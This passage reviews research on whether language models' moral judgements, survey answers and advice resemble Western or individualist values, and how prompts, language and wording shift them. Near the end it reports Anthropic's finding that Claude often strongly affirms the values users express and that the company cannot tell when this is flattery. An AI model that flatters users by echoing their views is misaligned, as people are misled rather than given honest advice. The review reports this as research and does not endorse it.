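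The second difficulty is matching languages to countries. Researchers record people's preferences by country and models' preferences by language, so they must decide which countries each language represents. English is spoken in Britain, Jamaica and much of Nigeria. Jin and colleagues' list uses only French for Benin and only English for Rwanda, where most people speak another language at home. Spanish is especially hard to match because Spain and Latin America belong to different clusters. The models in Vida and colleagues' study answered in Spanish much as they did in Western languages, perhaps because they were trained on text written in Spain.

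Naming a culture in the prompt avoids the need for translation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three models in English to answer as, for example, a German or a Japanese person. They then measured how far the models' preferences were from the average for Western or Eastern countries, using nine AMCEs.

| Model | Distance from Western people when answering as Westerners | Distance from Eastern people when answering as Easterners |
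|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

Both GPT models imitated Eastern people slightly better than Western ones, though all the distances between the models' answers and people's were large. One would expect the opposite if the models reproduced Western morality best. Kim and colleagues also found that models' answers varied more between personas than people's answers vary between groups. Politics had the greatest effect on GPT-4o. It favoured people of high status when given a conservative persona and people of low status when given a progressive one, whereas human conservatives and progressives answer the dilemmas much alike. Models may thus exaggerate the differences between groups as well as the preferences they share.

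None of these studies correlated a model's answers in each language with individualism scores, so nobody has directly tested whether models reproduce the link found among people. Jin and colleagues' public data would allow a first attempt. Researchers could compare the share of dilemmas in which a model spares the larger group in each language with the individualism of the countries where people speak that language. They would need to allow for related languages, as in comparisons between countries. They would also need a model whose answers leave room for variation, because one that always saves the larger group in every language can't show a correlation.

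### Who gets the kidney

The Moral Machine covers only self-driving cars, and models may have been trained on a lot of text about it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses a different dilemma, in which two patients need the only available kidney and differ in characteristics such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. It compares the answers of models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those people gave to the same questions in earlier studies.

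Every choice is between one patient and another, so the study can't measure the preference for sparing more people, but it does test the preference for sparing the young. The human respondents came mainly from WEIRD populations, so a model that had simply absorbed Western preferences should answer as they did.

In the first experiment, each model answered 14 questions 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models usually agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When the patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependents, as people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. The models disagreed too much with one another to support a general claim that they give little weight to family ties, which might look like an extreme form of individualism.

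The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17 per cent of human answers departed from the majority's choice, while the share of each model's answers that departed from its own usual choice ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues left the temperature at 1, which allows answers to vary, so a temperature of zero can't explain the uniformity.

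A second experiment tested how respondents weighed the characteristics against each other, using eight imaginary patients, each either 30 or 70 years old, a rare or a frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human respondents generally put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking habits or cancer history. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the rare drinker, whatever the patients' ages.

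A model's preference for the young can therefore look normal when only age differs, but be much too strong or too weak when something else differs too. This supports the idea that the conflicting results for age in the car dilemmas come partly from differences in how many attributes vary at once.

The models disagreed with people most on questions that Dickerson and colleagues took from a study of controversial cases. They agreed with people where over 90 per cent gave the same answer, but where people were divided, most models often chose the patient whom the majority had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting. A concern for years of life would also favour larger groups and younger people in the car dilemmas, but these models gave it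 more weight than the mostly Western respondents did.

Dickerson and colleagues then let respondents toss a coin instead of choosing. People did so fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Hosseini, who led the research at Pennsylvania State University, suggests in Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026) that people may toss the coin because they are reluctant to take responsibility for the outcome. In *Act or Escalate?*, by contrast, models escalated most of their decisions, so how certain models appear may depend on which alternatives researchers offer and which models they test.

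Finally, the researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models became much better at predicting other decisions by the same people. Qwen 3 14B improved most, from 58 to 77 per cent correct. Its preferences about drinking and dependents moved towards the participants', and it began to toss coins, though often in the wrong cases. A few thousand examples can change how a model answers moral dilemmas, so a finished model's preferences may depend as much on its later training as on the text it first learned from.

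## Language models answering value surveys

The World Values Survey covers a much wider range of values than dilemmas, which test one narrow kind of moral judgement. Atari and colleagues used it for the first broad test of the resemblance claim. They asked a GPT model the questions from the survey's seventh wave and sampled 1,000 answers to each, about the size of a national sample. They compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

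For each nation, they correlated GPT's answers with the nation's average answers across all the variables. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between this similarity and cultural distance was −0.70, so GPT's answers tended to match people's less well in nations more culturally distant from the United States. A separate analysis that grouped similar populations placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

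This correlation measures how similarity varies between nations, not how high it is in any of them. It also isn't specific to Western culture, because similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both income per head and the UN's Human Development Index. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these influences by scoring 64 countries on each of the five WEIRD traits. With all five scores in one regression, national wealth was the strongest predictor of similarity to GPT-3.5, and being Western was the only other significant one.

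Atari and colleagues also tested how GPT groups objects. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which are the same kind of thing. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices across 20 such sets were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

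Another task measures individualism more directly. People in WEIRD societies tend to complete the sentence "I am…" with personal traits, while people in other societies more often mention family and social roles. When asked how an average person might complete it, GPT mostly listed personal traits. Since the question was about people in general rather than GPT itself, the result suggests that the model treats WEIRD people's self-image as typical of everyone.

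Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was an outlier compared with all the human populations, though researchers quote this finding less often. They combined questions whose answers tend to go together into a smaller number of dimensions. GPT was close to WEIRD countries on the two dimensions that captured the most variation between populations, but it was unlike any country in the survey on the third and fourth. Its answers were therefore more like Americans' than like Ethiopians', but not typical of Americans.

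### Positions on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their people's answers to ten survey questions. These include how important God is, whether homosexuality is justifiable and how proud people are of their nationality. The researchers asked the models in English to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase, but all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

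The models differed considerably on the axis from traditional to secular values, but all of them leaned towards self-expression. The self-expression axis overlaps with Hofstede's idea of individualism, so the models' most consistent resemblance to Western cultures is also the one most relevant to the individualism explanation.

The lean toward self-expression has persisted in other models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several built in China. Two refused some of the questions, so they could not be placed on the map. The other ten were all in the self-expressive half.

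A weakness of these tests is that models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training, since the survey is decades old and widely discussed online. Partly for this reason, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey instead. They compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people interviewed in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored the match between each model and each person from 0 to 1, according to how far apart their answers were.

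Swedes matched the models best on average and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The match was also closer for richer and better-educated people, and for Protestants than for Muslims and Orthodox Christians. The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to have similar mixes of age, income, education and other characteristics. The models therefore resemble some Europeans much more than others, so "Western" is too broad a label for the people they resemble.

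The overall scores are less informative than these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer, so a model that often chooses the middle scores fairly well whatever people believe.

### Naming a country in the question

If the variation claim is right, naming a country in the prompt will move a model's answers towards those of people in that country. Tao and colleagues asked the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The table shows the distance on the map between GPT-4o's answers and the real survey results.

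| Country or territory | Distance by default | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of 71 per cent of countries. This worked worst mainly for countries that its default answers already matched, where almost any change would move it further away. Still, GPT-4o doesn't simply imitate Western countries best, since it came within 0.36 units of Jordanians' answers but missed Finns' by 2.43.

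Later studies also found only partial corrections. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts, which usually moved models away from their Western default, but their answers still fitted some countries badly. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 31B moved towards each country it was told to imitate but stopped short. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in the car dilemmas, where models exaggerated the differences between the groups they imitated.

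People rarely ask a chatbot to answer as if it were from a particular country, but they may mention where they are from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. The user either stated their country ("I am from Jordan"), told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. Four models answered 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries in seven languages.

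Wedgwood and colleagues measured shift and gain on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is the distance between the new answer and the model's answer to the same question in English with no country mentioned. The gain is how much closer the new answer is to the real distribution of answers in that country. A negative gain means the new answer is further from that distribution.

| Model | User's country: shift | User's country: gain | Role-play: shift | Role-play: gain | Forecast: shift | Forecast: gain |
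|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 | −0.007 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

Stating the user's country changed the answers noticeably but brought them only slightly closer to those of real people. GPT-5.4's answers were 0.343 from the survey results before the country was stated and 0.336 after. Some of the change came from the language of the prompts, because most were in the country's own language. Translation alone shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 and left them slightly further from people's.

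The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because each gave a single answer, while people in a country give different answers. If a model moves from "agree" to "disagree" because most Jordanians disagree, it gets closer to the majority but further from the minority. The gain is therefore usually smaller than the shift, even when a model moves in the right direction. But this can't explain Qwen3's negative gain, or why GPT-5.4's gain was ten times as large with a forecast as with a mention of the user's country.

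Three of the four models did best at forecasting, so they have some information about national differences that they don't use when they are told only where the user is from. It isn't obvious that they should use it, since a Jordanian who asks whether divorce is justifiable may not want the answer most Jordanians would give.

Forecasting brought the largest gains for countries that differ sharply from the model's defaults. GPT-5.4 gained 0.114 on average for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, but only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Answers to questions about religion improved most. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found, and failed to predict the high level in China. The models seem to have learned well-known contrasts between countries rather than the details of public opinion.

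*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested the variation claim on explicitly moral questions. It compared models' ratings of 19 behaviours, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, with average ratings in 55 countries. The correlation was 0.44 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.33 for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4o did considerably better than most, but the study scored it by a different method.

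Even a high correlation here would be weak evidence that a model can predict how countries differ, because the figures combine differences between countries with differences between behaviours. For example, people almost everywhere find divorce more acceptable than political violence. A model could do fairly well by learning how people generally rank the behaviours and giving the same 19 ratings for every country.

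### How wording changes a model's apparent culture

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that models' survey answers often reflect the questionnaire rather than the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the format, for example by reversing a scale that ran from "very important" to "not at all important", or by having the model reply in words instead of with a number.

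On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the options might therefore change which country a model appeared to resemble.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they asked models for decisions rather than opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and had the models rate the letters or choose between them. The models' preference between individualist and collectivist letters changed significantly depending on whether they judged as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

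Leaving out a neutral option can also produce an apparent preference. When GPT-4o had to say whose lives it valued more, it ranked people from 11 countries unequally. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Bigman and Gray's respondents answered similarly when the car dilemmas included a neutral option.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They told models to answer as people from particular countries, and found that the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from those of real populations as the populations' answers were from one another. With automatically improved prompts, the ratio was 1.94. But the test compares a model's single answer to each question with a country's average answer, and individuals usually differ from their country's average more than national averages differ from one another. A real Nigerian might well score above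 1 too. That could explain much of the 1.94, though probably not the 6.14.

Nguyen and Ahmad found similar instability on the cultural map. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units. That is more than the distance between GPT-4o and Uruguay, which Tao and colleagues put at roughly 1.57 units. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated homosexuality differently from its first answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

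To measure this instability, they divided the noise in a model's answers by the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent). In those cases, a single test can't reliably distinguish one model's answer from another's.

A high ratio doesn't undermine the general Western lean, however, because the denominator measures differences between models, not between models and countries. Suppose all the models rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 10, with a spread of 0.5 between models and noise of 1. The ratio would be 2, and ranking the models would be pointless, but they would all still be far from a country whose average rating was 2.

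Random answers can also look like a Western lean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models an American census survey and found that many of their answers depended on the order and labels of the options. Some models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to remove this effect, the answers became almost uniformly random. The models then seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

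The same could happen with countries. If nearly everyone in one country rates the importance of God at 10, while answers in another are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a model that picks numbers at random will look much more like the second country, although it has no religious views. If opinion on religion and sexuality is more divided in Western countries, some early evidence of Western values in language models could have arisen this way.

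Randomness probably doesn't fully explain the answers of newer models. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o and three others consistently gave homosexuality the highest rating for justifiability, which random answering would not produce. Ten of the 12 models also leaned in the same direction on the map, and the other two had no position on it. The evidence for a general lean towards self-expression is much stronger than the evidence that a given model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands.

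Khan and colleagues say their results should not be taken to show that surveys of models are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance and try to disprove their own findings. Question wording also affects people, and *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that models share some of people's response biases. But international surveys try to ask everyone the same question in the same way, so comparisons with models need at least as much care.

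### Answers that match no population

A model could also give consistent answers that don't resemble those of any group of people. *Machine Bias* (2025) reports that models answering opinion polls are strongly biased and vary little on each topic, but that the direction of the bias changes randomly between topics. If so, a model might answer like a Dutch person on religion and like nobody in particular on trust. Averaging its answers over many topics would then wrongly suggest a coherent culture.

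Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They queried each of 106 models 150,000 times and compared the models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction (the wish to think and act independently). The two most different countries were 0.484 apart on their measure, and most models were further than that from every country.

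Some of this distance may come from the method. The models answered in hundreds of invented situations, some of them stressful, while the people answered in an ordinary interview. But Atari and colleagues had also found GPT to be an outlier when they used the survey's own questions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models with types of respondent. Nine of the 12 leading commercial models in their main comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were closest to a type that places unusual weight on excitement, power and self-direction. About one respondent in ten belongs to this type, and the share varies by country. A model may therefore resemble an uncommon type of person more than it resembles any country's population.

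These findings rule out the claim that models simply reproduce Western opinion, but not the weaker claim that they resemble Western populations most. A model that always gives homosexuality a 10 is more accepting than any country where even one respondent gives a 9. GPT-4's preference for the larger group in the car dilemmas was also stronger than any country's.

If the biases were purely random, different models would lean in different directions, but the models on the cultural map share a lean towards self-expression. The bias may well be unpredictable on many topics but consistent across models on questions about sexuality and personal freedom, which count heavily towards a model's position on that axis.

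### Average answers and the spread of answers

Whether a model resembles a country also depends on what researchers compare. Atari and colleagues correlated average answers, while Qi and colleagues compared whole distributions. The model that most resembles a country by one method can differ from the one that does by the other.

In an invented example, people in two countries rate their agreement with a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Opinion in country P is polarised, while most people in country Q answer near the middle. Model A always answers 3, and model B varies its answers. The table shows the percentage of answers at each point.

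| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.60 |
| Country Q | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 3.4 | 2.44 |

Model A has exactly the right average for both countries, and model B's average is 0.4 too high for both. One can compare the whole distributions by measuring how many points an answer would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, model A is 1.4 points from country P, while model B is only 0.4 points away. Model A is closer to country Q, at 0.6 points compared with 0.8 for model B. Model A also seems to resemble Q much more than P, although its average matches both equally well. A model with little variation tends to look closest to populations whose members mostly agree.

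Real models often resemble model A. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national population. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 15 per cent for DeepSeek V4. Even when a model's answers vary between runs, they may not vary as people's do, since a model can alternate between two answers that few people would give. Post-training may account for some of the uniformity.

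Abels and colleagues tried to correct the average and the spread of models' answers separately, testing models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. To correct the average, they turned real respondents' answers to some survey questions into short descriptions of their values, then had a model answer other questions as each of those people. This brought the models' average answers closer to the real average for the respondents' country than naming the country did, with the largest improvements for countries such as Ghana. The models may therefore be able to predict a person's answers from a description of their values, but not which values Ghanaians tend to hold.

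The answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would increase the variation by making less likely answers more probable, but it would also change the average. For example, if a model gives the answers 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, the average is 2.75. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 59, 26 and 15 per cent and lowers the average to 2.45.

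Abels and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the probabilities a second time:

new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(βr)

where T is the temperature and β is a number chosen to restore the original average. To set T for one question, they used people's real answers to the others. The resulting spread was much closer to that of human respondents, and the averages stayed the same. Because the method needs real survey data to set the temperature, it can improve a simulation of public opinion but can't show whose opinions a model expresses by default.

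## Advice on family, marriage and work, and values in real conversations

People often ask a chatbot what to do about an unhappy marriage or a job offer abroad, but they rarely ask it to rate divorce on a ten-point scale. The advice may reflect values that a questionnaire misses. For example, a model that rates family as very important might still tell most people to take the job abroad.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely stated values match advice. The study turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each action expressed a different value, such as tradition, security or self-direction. Five American and five Chinese models answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire, as did 47 Americans. The importance respondents gave a value in the questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often they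 chose actions expressing it, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' scores varied by 9.3 per cent when the questionnaire was reworded, but by only 2.5 per cent when the requests for advice were.

All ten models favoured almost the same values in their advice, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation among people is noise, because each person answered only about 100 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000. The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the human average. This is consistent with the resemblance claim, but the study had no participants from other countries, so it can't show that the models match Americans better than anyone else.

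Models' advice isn't necessarily more Western than their survey answers. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) reports that models often matched different cultures better when they could answer freely than when they had to pick an option.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) compared models' advice with Hofstede's country scores. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used the World Values Survey instead. It posed ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career. In others, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents at home, an employee thinks a manager is wrong, and someone's family is arranging their marriage to a person they feel nothing for.

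Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under four conditions:

| Condition | Language | Country stated? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | United States |
| 2 | The country's main language | No | The nine other countries |
| 3 | The country's main language | Yes ("I am from India") | The nine other countries |
| 4 | English | Yes | The nine other countries |

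Three models each answered ten dilemmas in 28 combinations of country and condition, giving 840 answers. The main language for Nigeria was English, so its second condition repeated the American prompts.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and matched each dilemma with one survey question. The local score was the country's average answer to that question, converted to the same 1-to-5 scale.

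gap = advice score − local score

A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than local opinion. In the study's example, advice to an Indian woman about her career scores 3.9 and the local score is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82.

The gap averaged +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), where local scores were lowest. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

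The gap also varied by topic. It was widest for the woman's career (+1.85), the arranged marriage (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44). For the employee who disagreed with a manager, it was −0.26, so the advice seemed more deferential than local opinion. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models learned to advise caution at work from human-resources guides and management forums.

Naming the country made the advice somewhat less individualist. Across the nine countries, the average score fell from 3.94 in the local language alone to 3.74 when the user also named the country. Language had a smaller and less consistent effect. When the user named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's didn't differ significantly.

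A model told to answer as a native speaker of a language may give different advice than it gives when answering in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared the two methods using 600 questions from an online forum. In one question, a person's boyfriend answered every complaint with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Writing in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Across eight models, the native-speaker instruction led to more confrontational choices. Won and Hu caution that neither method shows what real speakers of a language would advise.

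### What the local scores measure

Jeripity Venkata's published tables are detailed enough to recalculate each country's results. Some of the gaps below differ slightly from the study's because of rounding.

| Country | Local score | Average advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
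| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

India's gap is only the fifth largest, and those of Russia, China and Brazil are larger. The models also adapted to Indian users more than the gap suggests. Their advice to Indians averaged 3.04, almost exactly balanced, compared with 4.23 in the American condition.

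The American gap points to a problem with the method. The models may be more individualist than Americans, but at least part of the gap probably arises because a 3 for a piece of advice doesn't mean the same as a 3 for a country. Jeripity Venkata says that 1 and 5 on the local scale are the ends of the survey's answer scale. But China has a local score of exactly 1.00 on one question and Japan exactly 5.00 on two, which would require every respondent there to have given the same extreme answer. The scores seem instead to run from the most collectivist country to the most individualist. A country's position relative to others can't be subtracted from a judgement of how individualist some advice is. Taking the American gap as zero shrinks Nigeria's gap to about 1.2 and India's to less than 0.2.

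A more basic problem is that the study uses five survey questions for ten dilemmas, and at least two of the questions don't measure what the study uses them to measure. It uses question 71 to measure attitudes to authority, for the dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and parents who chose their child's degree. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an international catalogue of survey data, question 71 is about confidence in the government. That would explain why China is at the collectivist end of this question and Mexico at the individualist end, since people can distrust their government without being individualists. For the dilemma about the woman's career, the study uses question 75 to measure attitudes to gender, but IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists it as confidence in universities.

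The worked example also mistakenly uses 2.08, India's average over all five questions, instead of 1.00, its score on question 75 in the study's table. With 1.00, the gap would be +2.90, but neither number measures what Indians think about married women's careers.

The reversal at work therefore doesn't show that models defer to managers more than people do. The difference between topics is still informative, because it also appears in the advice scores. Adding the gaps back to the local scores gives an average of about 4.3 for advice on the woman's career and 3.1 for advice on the manager, so the models encouraged independence much more in marriage than at work, where their advice was roughly balanced.

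Japan's negative gap depends on its local score, which is higher than the United States' score. Hofstede's scores rank the two countries in the opposite order, and the scores that replaced his are almost the same for both. If Japan's local score were 3.0, the same advice would produce a gap of +0.68, close to the average. Jeripity Venkata found that the gap remained negative after leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but that check used the same kind of local scores for the other seven dilemmas.

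The two judges' advice scores correlated at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Random disagreement would largely cancel out over 840 answers, but a shared bias would not, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may lean towards individualism. The judges' instructions also included the user's country, so a judge might have rated the same sentence as more individualist when it was addressed to a Nigerian than to a German.

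Most of the people in the dilemmas also say what they want. The woman does "not want to give up" her career, and a person with severe anxiety, whose family objects to therapy, feels they need help. A model that simply helps users do what they want would score as individualist on such questions. Researchers could test for this by reversing the wishes, for example with a woman who wants to stay at home while her husband wants her to work. If a model supported her too, it would be favouring personal choice in general rather than careers over family.

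### When a custom conflicts with a preference

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) states the custom and the preference separately. In each scenario, a person visits or deals with someone in a particular country, where a local custom conflicts with what one or both of them would prefer. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner might want to start eating while the food is hot, although the custom is to wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

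The six main models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B allowed personal preference to override custom most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, while Mistral 7B almost always followed the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it. On average, the models allowed this more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. Changing the country shifted their choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender.

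Borah and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, Llama moved strongly towards allowing individual preferences and Qwen moved slightly in that direction, but the others moved towards following the custom, Mistral most of all. Post-training can therefore change how a model weighs customs against preferences, but the direction depends on the model. These were small models answering questions mostly about etiquette, so the result may not apply to large models advising on divorce.

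Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians let preferences guide their own behaviour more than they thought appropriate, while Americans let preferences guide theirs less. This is evidence against the view that Americans always put themselves first and Indians always defer to custom.

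Participants also disagreed more about scenarios set in their own country than about those set elsewhere. People may know the exceptions to their own customs but see foreign ones as fixed rules. Models have a similar difficulty with disagreement. Even for the best of them, GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation between variation in its answers and disagreement among people was only 0.24.

Three of the models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, followed customs more often than these participants did. This is the opposite of the individualist lean that Jeripity Venkata reports. The stakes may explain the difference, since waiting for a host is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career. Respecting a host's customs is also ordinary politeness in individualist countries.

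### What people hear in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the wild* studied real conversations because invented dilemmas can't show which values come up when people ask their own questions. It sampled 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude models from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It set aside those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210. Claude then labelled the values in each of these, so that no employee had to read private messages.

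The most common values concerned the quality of Claude's help. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) reports helpfulness in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Neither personal autonomy nor family duty was among the ten most common values, though respect for parents and ancestors appeared among thousands of rarer ones.

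The values Claude expressed differed by task. When people asked about romantic relationships, it was especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". A boundary limits what others may ask of a person, so this advice fits Hofstede's description of an individualist society with loose ties. But it could also be sensible advice for someone with a controlling partner in any country.

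Claude also tended to repeat the values that users expressed. It strongly supported them in 28.2 per cent of conversations, offered a different perspective on them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent. A user who speaks of duty to parents may therefore often hear that duty affirmed, although Claude offered a different perspective most often when people wanted psychological or interpersonal advice. Anthropic says it can't tell from these results when repeating a user's values is appropriate and when it is flattery.

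The published results don't include where the users lived, so they can't be used to test the resemblance or variation claim. Suppose three quarters of the people asking about relationships were American and a quarter were Indian. Claude might mention boundaries to 60 per cent of the Americans and 20 per cent of the Indians, or to 50 per cent of both. The overall figure would be 50 per cent in both cases, but Claude would treat the two groups differently only in the first. The labels may also hide differences, since they are short English phrases chosen by Claude.

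Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, and found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour, such as correcting details and asking for evidence, in English and Russian. The company notes that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker could get different impressions of the same business plan. However, none of the study's four scales runs from individualism to collectivism, and a warm reply can still advise someone to leave home.

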